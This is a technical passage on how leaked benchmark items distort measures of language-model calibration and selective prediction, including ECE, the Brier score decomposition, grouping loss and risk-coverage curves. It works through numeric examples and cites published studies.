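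Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If the four options on a partly memorised question have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.125 and 0.125, about 45% of direct answers would be the leading option at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises the share to about 63%. At a temperature of 0, every answer is the same. An evaluator who samples at a low temperature could therefore find near-total agreement on questions that the model has barely memorised.

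### Stated confidence and the SciQ results

Michael and colleagues found that ten of their eleven models were underconfident on SciQ, a public set of multiple-choice science questions, meaning that their average stated confidence was lower than their accuracy. The most underconfident was OpenAI's o3, which got 98% of the questions right with an average stated confidence of 83%, for an ECE of 0.15.

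Leakage could produce such a result. Suppose o3 would have scored 90% without any leaked questions while stating 83% confidence, making it underconfident by 7 points. If leaked answers raised its accuracy to 98% and its stated confidence stayed at 83%, the gap would grow to 15 points and its measured calibration would get worse. An overconfident model would instead look better calibrated. If it stated 90% confidence and scored 80%, a leak that raised its accuracy by 10 points would close the gap.

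Nobody has shown that this happened on SciQ, though. Michael and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included SciQ's answers, and think this even more likely than for the life tables behind LifeEval. They didn't test for it, and instead attribute the underconfidence to stated confidence rising too little on easy questions. The results for o3 on their other public question sets fit this explanation well.

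| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 98.1% | 82.7% | 0.15 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 97.7% | 75.6% | 0.22 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 96.5% | 81.5% | 0.15 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 0.04 |

On three of the four sets, o3's average confidence was almost the same, although its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. It looks well calibrated on BoolQ mainly because its accuracy there happened to be close to its usual confidence. The table can't rule out leakage, because SAT-EN and LSAT-AR are also public and may have leaked. But whether a set is public doesn't determine the direction of the error, since the other ten models were overconfident on BoolQ, which is also public.

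Research on models' internals also suggests that stated confidence is partly separate from knowledge of the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether an answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration a lot. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. When stated confidence is already near its maximum, leaked questions can hardly raise it, so they would mostly reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy.

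Stated confidence can track accuracy much more closely in other models, particularly after training. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between the two before any special training and 0.73 after fine-tuning models to predict their own accuracy. Part of that rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the first figure uses numbers the models wrote and the second uses a readout from their internal activity. A model with this kind of training might well state higher confidence on a leaked question, because it has learned to predict that it will get the question right.

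### Confidence before and after reasoning

How much leakage affects a model's stated confidence could also depend on whether the model states it before or after answering. Before answering, the model has only the question, which may be familiar, while afterwards it also has its own solution, which it may have recalled. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.5 at chance.

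| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

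Confidence stated after answering was usually more informative than confidence stated before, but the reverse was true for Claude on logic puzzles. Kale capped all outputs at 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short, so the maths and logic results may not hold for models that reason at length. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Confidence mostly improved modestly after answering, and it improved most in mathematics. Even when Finlay and colleagues trained a model to give estimates both before and after answering, the two differed only a little. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

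None of these comparisons separated leaked questions from new ones. Writing out an answer barely changed the ECE on trivia, which is mostly recall. Answering a memorised maths problem is also recall, so the trivia results suggest that a model's confidence before and after writing out a solution would be similar on leaked problems and differ more on new ones. If so, a benchmark with many leaked items would understate how much working through a new problem improves a model's calibration.

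Stated confidence also seems to adjust poorly when a model has seen little about a subject. When Kale translated the trivia questions into Marathi, an Indian language, the ECE of the confidence GPT-5.4 stated before answering rose only from 0.195 to 0.205. On 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local events, using regional news, it was 0.421. Kale acknowledges that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways as well, so limited exposure may explain only part of the increase.

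### Familiar questions without a correct answer

When a question leaks without its answer, the training loss covers only the question's words. Training on those words doesn't directly favour any option, so the token probability of the model's answer has no direct reason to rise. Any rise in confidence would have to come from familiarity with the question.

A model can reproduce a question's wording without being able to answer it. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 17 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a US school maths competition. AIME 2025 was held after the model's release, and the model still completed 5 of its 30 problems exactly, presumably because some endings are predictable. Yet it solved only 4 of the 30 problems from 2024 when given them in full, and averaged 18% over 16 sampled answers. Reddy and Karmakar asked six models to fill in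 a masked wrong option in MMLU questions. Five of them reproduced between 13% and 21% of these options word for word, which is hard to explain without exposure to the question text. They also correctly filled in a masked word in the question at least half the time, but many such words are easy to guess from context.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that recognition can affect a model's behaviour separately from knowledge. The study searched Google's Gemma 2 models for internal components that respond to names of players, films, cities and songs. One component was active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and another almost only for names it couldn't. Boosting the "unknown" component made the smaller model decline nearly every question. Boosting the "known" component for a made-up basketball player, Wilson Brown,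 made the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name. It already leaned towards "yes" for unknown names, and boosting the "known" component moved it further in that direction. This is evidence that a recognition signal can raise expressed certainty without adding knowledge. But the effect was small, the intervention was artificial, and the component responds to names the model knows facts about, not to familiar test questions. In a related model, they found a different component that predicted errors before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.73. So a model may have an internal signal that it doesn't know an answer even when the question is familiar.

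In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that memorising problems makes models more confident. They had four models write science and engineering tasks that the models judged feasible, then changed terms, numbers and the language of the instructions. The models judged between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the altered tasks infeasible. Memorisation could explain this, but the researchers didn't check whether the original tasks were in any training data. They also kept only originals that had passed the feasibility check. They inspected just 10% of the altered tasks by hand, so some of the rejected ones may no longer have made sense.

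Comparing a model's confidence on original and reworded questions measures familiarity more directly. *MMBench-Live* (2026) did this with a Qwen model that handles images and text, and found a smaller difference in confidence on its new benchmark than on the older MMBench. The paper treats this difference as a proxy for memorisation, not proof of a leak. Familiarity with a question and recall of its answer could each raise confidence on the original wording, so the comparison also can't separate the two.

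If a question leaks with a wrong answer, sample agreement can mislead as much as token probability, because the model will repeat the memorised answer across samples. Ten matching answers aren't independent confirmation when they all come from the same memorised text. Stated confidence may be high as well. When Kale examined 200 wrong answers by hand, the ones containing invented facts had the highest stated confidence, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards.

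Asking a model about competing answers can reveal some unfounded confidence. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate answers to each question separately. Its total confidence across the candidates tended to be higher on questions it had got wrong, because it accepted several incompatible answers. The same pattern might appear when a model recognises a question but doesn't know the answer. The method probably wouldn't detect a firmly memorised wrong answer, since the model could accept that answer and reject the others, as it would with a correct one.

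## What leaked items do to expected calibration error and the Brier score

A benchmark score pools leaked and clean items, which can differ in both confidence and accuracy. Small arithmetic examples can show exactly whether the mixture looks better or worse calibrated than the clean items alone. The examples below use invented numbers except where a named study supplies them. "Gap" means the signed difference, confidence minus accuracy.

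### How leaked and clean gaps combine

Suppose a share λₘ of the items in confidence bin m leaked. Mean confidence and accuracy are both averages over items, so the bin's pooled gap is the weighted mean of the leaked gap and the clean gap:

$$g_m = \lambda_m\, g_m^{\text{leaked}} + (1-\lambda_m)\, g_m^{\text{clean}}$$

ECE uses the absolute value of this gap. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

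$$|g_m| \le \lambda_m\,|g_m^{\text{leaked}}| + (1-\lambda_m)\,|g_m^{\text{clean}}|$$

The last step is to weight each bin by its share of all items and add up the bins. With λ for the leaked share of the whole test, this gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \lambda\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{leaked}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}}$$

The two sides are equal when the leaked and clean gaps never have opposite signs in the same bin. All three ECEs have to use the same bin edges.

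*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for a single group of answers. The binned ECE equals the true ECE only if no bin includes both confidence levels where the model is overconfident and levels where it is underconfident. Otherwise the binned ECE is too low.

### Example A: leaked items hide overconfidence

In example A, a model is overconfident on 700 clean items and almost perfectly calibrated on 300 leaked ones.

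| Group | Items | Confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 700 | 0.92 | 504 | 0.72 | +0.20 |
| Leaked | 300 | 0.98 | 297 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 0.938 | 801 | 0.801 | +0.137 |

The ECE on the clean items is 0.20. With ten equal bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, so the pooled ECE is the absolute value of the pooled gap, 0.137. With twenty bins, the clean items fall between 0.90 and 0.95 and the leaked items between 0.95 and 1, so the pooled ECE is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.143.

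Most of the fall from 0.20 comes from dilution, in which well-calibrated leaked items take up part of the average. Dilution alone lowers the ECE to 0.143. The remaining 0.006 of the fall comes from cancellation, in which overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in the other within a bin. When the two groups' gaps have opposite signs, cancellation removes twice the smaller group's contribution. Here the contributions are 0.140 and 0.003.

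Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real image classifier, without any leaked images. In the confidence bin from 0.9 to 1, the classifier's average confidence and accuracy differed by only about 2 points. But among images with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91, it was right only 50% of the time. Most images in the bin had confidence above 0.98 and were classified accurately, so they dominated the average. Thoroughly memorised questions would also collect near a confidence of 1.

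Using more bins can reduce cancellation. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In principle, this method would separate the two groups in example A, because the leaked items have higher confidence and higher accuracy. But no choice of bins can undo the dilution, because the inequality caps the pooled ECE at 0.143.

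Measures without fixed bins have the same limit. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the range of confidence with the largest error, where the error is the gap in that range multiplied by the share of items in it. In example A, the worst range contains only the clean items, and its error is 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14. This result doesn't depend on the number of bins, but it is still well below the gap of 0.20 that users would see on new questions.

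### Example B: leaked items make calibration look worse

In example B, the model is perfectly calibrated on 700 clean items, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.75. On 300 leaked items, its accuracy is 0.99 but its confidence is 0.85, so confidence minus accuracy is −0.14. The clean ECE is 0 and the pooled ECE is 0.3 × 0.14, or 0.042.

Example B could arise when the model states its confidence or has partly memorised the questions. Token probabilities should look more like example A when the training data contained many copies of the questions. The same leak in the same model could therefore lower the pooled ECE for one confidence signal and raise it for another.

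Writing K for the amount that cancellation removes, the difference between the pooled and clean scores is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}} = \lambda\,(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{leaked}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}}) - K$$

Because K is never negative, the pooled ECE is always too low when the leaked items are better calibrated than the clean ones. When the leaked items are worse calibrated, the pooled ECE is too high only if their extra error, multiplied by the leaked share, is larger than K.

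Leaked items can lower the pooled ECE even when they are worse calibrated than the clean ones, because the two gaps cancel. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.85 on every item, with an accuracy of 0.80 on 700 clean items and 0.99 on 300 leaked ones. Confidence minus accuracy is +0.05 on the clean items and −0.14 on the leaked ones, so the leaked items are almost three times as badly calibrated. The overall accuracy is 0.857, which makes the pooled ECE only 0.007. A developer would therefore report near-perfect calibration for a model that is overconfident by an average of 5 percentage points on new questions.

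Such a result also depends on the number of bins. If the clean items had a confidence of 0.849 and the leaked ones 0.851, the ECE with ten bins would still be 0.007. With twenty bins, a bin edge at 0.85 would separate the groups and raise the ECE to 0.076.

Rossellini and colleagues give a more extreme case. A model has a confidence of 0.75 on every item and is right on three-quarters of them, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence were very slightly lower on the items it gets right and very slightly higher on those it gets wrong, its exact ECE, computed without bins, would be just over 0.375. A large difference between the ECE at ten and at twenty bins could therefore indicate cancellation within bins, although noise in small bins can also produce one.

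### Items that move to another bin

The inequality compares the pooled ECE with the ECEs of the two groups after the leak. It doesn't limit how far the pooled ECE can be from the counterfactual ECE, which is the ECE of a model trained on the same data without the test items. Leakage changes the model's confidence on an item and can move the item to another bin, so items that would have offset each other without the leak may no longer do so.

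Suppose an uncontaminated model has a confidence of 0.75 on each of 1,000 questions. It gets 85% of the 500 easy ones right and 65% of the 500 hard ones. The errors cancel, so its ECE is 0. The hard questions leaked into a second model's training data, which raised both its confidence and its accuracy on them to 0.97.

| Quantity | ECE |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual (no leak, all questions) | 0 |
| Leaked questions only | 0 |
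| Clean questions only | 0.10 |
| Pooled | 0.05 |

The ECE has risen from 0 to 0.05, even though the leaked questions are perfectly calibrated and nothing about the easy ones has changed. The leak moved the hard questions out of the bin, where they had been offsetting the model's underconfidence on the easy ones. Leaked items can also lower the ECE if they move into a bin where they offset an existing error.

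### The signed gap mixes linearly

The signed gap over a whole test needs no bins and no absolute values, so it is always the exact weighted mean of the two groups:

$$G_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,G_{\text{leaked}} + (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{clean}}$$

The overall gap is +0.137 in example A and −0.042 in example B, regardless of how the bins are drawn. An evaluator who knows the leaked share and the leaked gap can solve this equation for the clean gap. In example A, the clean gap is (0.137 + 0.003)/0.7 = 0.20.

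ECE doesn't allow this, because the pooled score doesn't show how much cancelled. It does give a range:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{leaked}}}{1-\lambda} \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{leaked}}}{1-\lambda}$$

The lower limit comes from rearranging the mixture inequality, and the upper limit assumes as much cancellation as possible. With ten bins, the range is 0.191 to 0.200 in example A, but 0 to 0.12 in example B, where the leaked items are badly calibrated.

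An evaluator without a list of leaked items could use this range with an estimate of the leaked share, but the share alone isn't enough to correct the score, because the range also depends on the model's ECE on the leaked questions. Suppose 24% of MMLU's questions had leaked, as *Gaperon* found for OLMo-2, and a model had a pooled ECE of 0.05 on the test. If its ECE on the leaked questions were 0.01, the clean ECE would be between 0.063 and 0.069. If its ECE on the leaked questions were 0.15, the clean ECE could be between 0.018 and 0.113.

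The signed gap can still be small when large errors cancel across bins. Suppose the model had only partly memorised the 300 leaked items in example A, so it got them all right with a confidence of 0.45. The signed gap would be 0.140 − 0.165, or −0.025, but the ECE would be 0.305 because the two groups would be in different bins.

### Rankings between models

Two models with identical calibration on clean items can get different scores when different shares of the test leaked into their training data. The table shows pooled ECE for models that behave as in examples A and B, but with leaked shares of 10% and 50%.

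| Behaviour on clean and leaked items | Clean ECE | Pooled ECE, 10% leaked | Pooled ECE, 50% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in example A (ten bins) | 0.20 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| As in example B | 0 | 0.014 | 0.070 |

In example A, the more contaminated model appears almost twice as well calibrated. If the models' shares of leaked items were swapped on a second benchmark, their ranking would swap too. In example B, the more contaminated model ranks last. Contamination could therefore raise or lower a model's place on a leaderboard, depending on how the models' confidence responds to it.

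Contamination can also make a worse-calibrated model rank ahead of a better one. Morosini and colleagues trained image classifiers that had test ECEs of 0.081 with SGD and 0.061 with AdamW. If 30% of the SGD network's test set were images from its training data, on which its ECE was 0, its pooled ECE would be about 0.7 × 0.081, or 0.057. It would then rank ahead of the AdamW network tested only on new images.

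### What leakage does to the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer with the same confidence adds 0.81. Because the score is an average over items, the pooled Brier score is exactly the weighted mean of the scores on the leaked and clean items.

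Its main use here is that it splits into three parts. Let a be the overall accuracy. For each distinct level of confidence k, let nₖ be the number of answers, confₖ the confidence and accₖ the accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_k-\mathrm{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

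Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better. It is zero when every level has the same accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and zero when all or none are.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on forecasting tournaments, describes uncertainty as something forecasters can't change, because it depends only on how often the events happen. This makes the Brier score's other two parts, reliability and resolution, easy to interpret. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), for example, novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were abnormal, and half were. After seeing an AI's cautious probabilities, one group improved its reliability from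 0.063 to 0.041, with no clear gain in resolution over the other groups. Uncertainty couldn't explain the change, because the mix of cells stayed the same.

When the forecast is a language model's confidence, however, the event is the model answering correctly. Leakage makes correct answers more common, so it changes the uncertainty term too. In example A, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Clean items | Leaked items | Pooled | Change from clean to pooled |
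|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0400 | 0.0001 | 0.0280 | −0.0120 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.0153 | +0.0153 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2016 | 0.0099 | 0.1594 | −0.0422 |
| Brier score | 0.2416 | 0.0100 | 0.1721 | −0.0695 |

The pooled Brier score is 0.07 better than the clean one. About 61% of this improvement comes from the uncertainty term, which is lower because the model got more answers right. Another 17% comes from better reliability.

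The other 22% comes from resolution, and it is misleading. Within each group, the model gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Pooling the groups creates resolution because answers at 0.98 are right more often than answers at 0.92. That difference separates leaked items from clean ones, so it is useless on a set of new questions. For the same reason, leakage also distorts measures of how well confidence ranks answers.

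In example B, the Brier score improves from 0.188 on the clean items to 0.140 on the pooled items, while ECE worsens from 0 to 0.042. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a model can have a lower squared error than another and still be less well calibrated. Leakage usually improves the Brier score because it raises accuracy, but partial memorisation can worsen it. A partly memorised item answered correctly with a confidence of 0.45 has a squared error of 0.30, more than the average of 0.24 for the clean items in example A.

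The three-part split is exact only when each confidence level is treated separately. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that grouping different confidence levels into one bin requires two more terms, the variance of confidence within bins and twice the within-bin covariance between confidence and outcome. In their data on sea temperature forecasts, the three parts alone added up to as much as 25% more than the true score when there were few bins.

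With ten bins, example A needs both the variance and covariance terms. Reliability appears to be 0.137², or 0.0188, instead of 0.0280, and resolution appears to be zero because only one bin is occupied. The three parts add up to 0.1782. Adding the variance, 0.0008, and subtracting the covariance term, 0.0068, gives the true total of 0.1721. Coarse bins therefore hide about a third of the calibration error in this example. The reduction is larger than for ECE because averaging reduces a squared error whenever the two gaps differ, even if they have the same sign.

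### Groups hidden at the same confidence

When leaked and clean items have exactly the same confidence, no choice of bins can separate them. *Beyond calibration: estimating the grouping loss of modern neural networks* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates this problem with a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to two groups, one with an accuracy of 0.6 and the other with an accuracy of 0.8. The model is calibrated at 0.7 overall, but overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

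Grouping loss measures this kind of error. For the Brier score, it is the average variance in the true probability of success among items with the same confidence. Researchers can't observe the true probability for each item, but they can compare the accuracy of groups, which gives a lower bound. For leaked and clean items at one confidence level, the bound is

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{leaked}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})^2$$

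In the earlier case with a confidence of 0.85 on every item, the grouping loss is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.19², or 0.0076, and the reliability term is 0.00005. ECE leaves out grouping loss, so it misses nearly all the measurable error in the model's confidence.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues look for hidden groups with a decision tree, which divides data through a series of yes-or-no splits. The tree divides items with similar confidence based on the network's internal activity, and the researchers then compare the groups' accuracy on separate data. They also correct for bin width, since wide bins make grouping loss look larger. On a contaminated benchmark, this method could find the leaked items only if they differed from the clean ones in the network's internal activity.

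Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the method on BART, an older language model, after fine-tuning it on five of the ten topics in a set of Yahoo Answers questions. They found grouping loss on the five topics left out of fine-tuning, but no evidence of it on the five included. Among 15 image classifiers, most had substantial grouping loss on unusual renditions such as paintings and tattoos, while the loss was small or absent on ordinary test photographs. New kinds of items may therefore contain hidden groups of their own, so a good overall score on clean items wouldn't guarantee calibration on every type of new question.

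The closest evidence on exposure comes from Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from whether its repeated answers contradicted each other. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but the model was better calibrated for people with many links to their Wikipedia pages than for people with few, and very poorly calibrated for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set.

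The number of links is a rough proxy for how often a person appears in training data, so this result fits the idea that exposure improves calibration on the exposed items. The result doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, since famous people's birth dates may also be easier to recall or check for other reasons. The study's estimate of this model's grouping loss was only 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114. Grouping loss is an average too, so a small, badly calibrated group barely changes it.

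*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports ECE computed in two ways for an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ECE was 0.067 with all classes pooled, but 0.224 when computed for each class and then averaged. Adjusting the classifier's confidence reduced the pooled ECE by 78%, to 0.015, but reduced the class-by-class average by only 19%, to 0.181. Small classes make the class-by-class average noisy, which probably inflates it, but the adjustment clearly improved the pooled score much more than calibration within each class.

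Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within each of many, possibly overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a standard of fairness. They were concerned that a lender could assign everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its most creditworthy members.

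Detommaso and colleagues make the same argument for language models. A model could be underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated on the two together. If a model were calibrated on leaked and clean items separately, its pooled ECE would be zero by the mixture inequality, whatever share of the items had leaked. Contamination would then not distort the ECE, though it could still inflate accuracy.

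In practice, multicalibration is approximate, and its tolerance is looser for small groups. Detommaso and colleagues allow each group an average squared calibration error of up to a chosen tolerance, α, divided by the group's share of the data. If 95% of a benchmark had leaked, the clean items would be a group with only 5% of the data. With α at 0.01, their average squared calibration error could be almost 0.2, equivalent to a constant gap of nearly 45 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

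The multicalibration guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also covers only groups that a limited computation can pick out from the available data, and a question's wording usually doesn't show whether the question leaked. Detommaso and colleagues formed their groups by clustering similar questions and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Groups based on subject matter could each contain both leaked and clean items. A model could then be calibrated within every subject but still overconfident on the clean items in each.

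## What leaked items do to selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, as in the case of the hospital that uses only answers above 0.9. The pooling effect that inflated resolution in example A also distorts the usual scores for selective prediction, and can do so even when ECE is perfect.

### Risk, coverage and ranking

Coverage is the share of items that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A model that answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong has a coverage of 40% and a risk of 5%. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage, from the few most confident answers up to the whole test. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) reports a risk of about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage for an image classifier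 tested on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It depends on accuracy as well as confidence, because even an ideal ranking leaves the model with its full error rate once it answers everything. An ideal ranking places every right answer above every wrong one. If the error rate at full coverage is r, its AURC is approximately

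$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

which is about 0.05 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. Geifman and colleagues subtract this from the measured AURC to get the excess AURC, which makes tests with different error rates easier to compare.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the model gives the right answer higher confidence, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

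All these scores depend only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would leave them unchanged but could make the ECE much worse. A model that gives its right answers a confidence of 0.25 and its wrong ones 0.15 ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy has a perfect ECE but a useless ranking. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can look deceptively low when confidences collapess into a narrow range near the average accuracy.

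Calibration and ranking do not always improve together in trained language models either. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several facts. They rewarded one version for correct answers and calibrated stated confidence, and another for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

| Training reward | ECE | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage |
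|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The calibrated version's confidence was only slightly higher on right answers than on wrong ones. On questions that all the trained versions got right or all got wrong, its confidence averaged 0.45 on right answers and 0.39 on wrong ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.52 for the version trained on ranking.

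### When leaked items rank above clean ones

Suppose a test has 300 leaked items and 700 clean ones, and a model correctly answers 297 of the leaked items and 490 of the clean ones. The model is more confident on every leaked item than on any clean one. Within each group, its confidence varies independently of whether the answer is right, so AUROC is 0.5 in both groups.

The pooled AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one, when each of the 787 right answers is paired with each of the 213 wrong ones.

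| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Share in the right order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | Clean | 297 × 210 = 62,370 | 1 | 62,370 |
| Leaked | Leaked | 297 × 3 = 891 | 0.5 | 445.5 |
| Clean | Clean | 490 × 210 = 102,900 | 0.5 | 51,450 |
| Clean | Leaked | 490 × 3 = 1,470 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 167,631 | | 114,265.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 114,265.5/167,631, or 0.68. All the improvement over 0.5 comes from pairs with one leaked and one clean item, which don't occur when a user asks only new questions.

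The risk-coverage curve is just as misleading. Up to 30% coverage, the model answers only leaked items, so the curve is flat at a risk of 1%. Beyond that, every additional answer is to a clean item and has a 30% chance of being wrong. At a coverage c above 0.3, the average risk is therefore

$$\text{risk}(c) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.01 + (c-0.3)\times 0.30}{c} = 0.30 - \frac{0.087}{c}$$

The curve rises steeply at first, reaching 12.6% at half coverage, and then levels off towards 21.3% at full coverage. The area under it is

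$$\text{AURC} = 0.3 \times 0.01 + \int_{0.3}^{1}\left(0.30 - \frac{0.087}{c}\right)dc = 0.213 - 0.087\ln\frac{1}{0.3} = 0.108$$

On the clean items alone, the risk is 30% at every coverage, so AURC is 0.30. Excess AURC, which subtracts the ideal AURC, is still much lower on the pooled test (0.084) than on the clean items (0.250), because the subtraction corrects for the lower error rate but not for the mixture of leaked and clean items.

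ECE might not reveal the problem. Suppose the model had a confidence of 0.99 on the leaked items and was right on 99% of them, while its confidences on the clean items were all very close to 0.70 and it was right on 70% of them. It would be almost perfectly calibrated on each group and on the pooled test. The hospital might see a risk of 1% at 30% coverage and set its threshold at 0.9. The model would then abstain on every new question. If the hospital lowered the threshold until the model answered 30% of new questions, 30% of those answers would be wrong.

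On real clean items, risk could even rise with the threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining more often usually raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy on the worst-performing group.

### Low coverage and strict risk targets

The same calculation works for any leaked share λ. Let a be the error rate on leaked items and b the error rate on clean ones. If the leaked items rank first and confidence is uninformative within each group, the risk at any coverage c of at least λ is

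$$\text{risk}(c) = b - \frac{\lambda(b-a)}{c}$$

The second term is how much leakage lowers the measured risk. Halving the coverage doubles this term, so a small leak that barely changes overall accuracy can greatly lower the curve at low coverage. The next table uses the same error rates, 1% on leaked items and 30% on clean ones.

| Coverage | Risk, no leak | Risk, 5% leaked | Risk, 30% leaked |
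|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 15.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 27.1% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 28.6% | 21.3% |

Coverage at a strict target risk has the same weakness. At a target risk of 5%, the model could answer 35% of the test when 30% of it had leaked, and 6% when 5% had leaked. On clean items, the model can't meet the target at any coverage. The small leak affects AUROC less, which is 0.53 with 5% leaked and 0.68 with 30%. As with ECE, a difference in leaked share alone could change how two models rank.

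AURC also gives most weight to the most confident answers, since an error near the top of the ranking raises the risk at almost every coverage level. In a test of 1,000 items, by the formula that Luo and colleagues use, an error on the most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking. Memorised wrong answers can therefore raise AURC a lot. If the ten most confident answers on that test were all memorised errors, risk would be 100% at 1% coverage.

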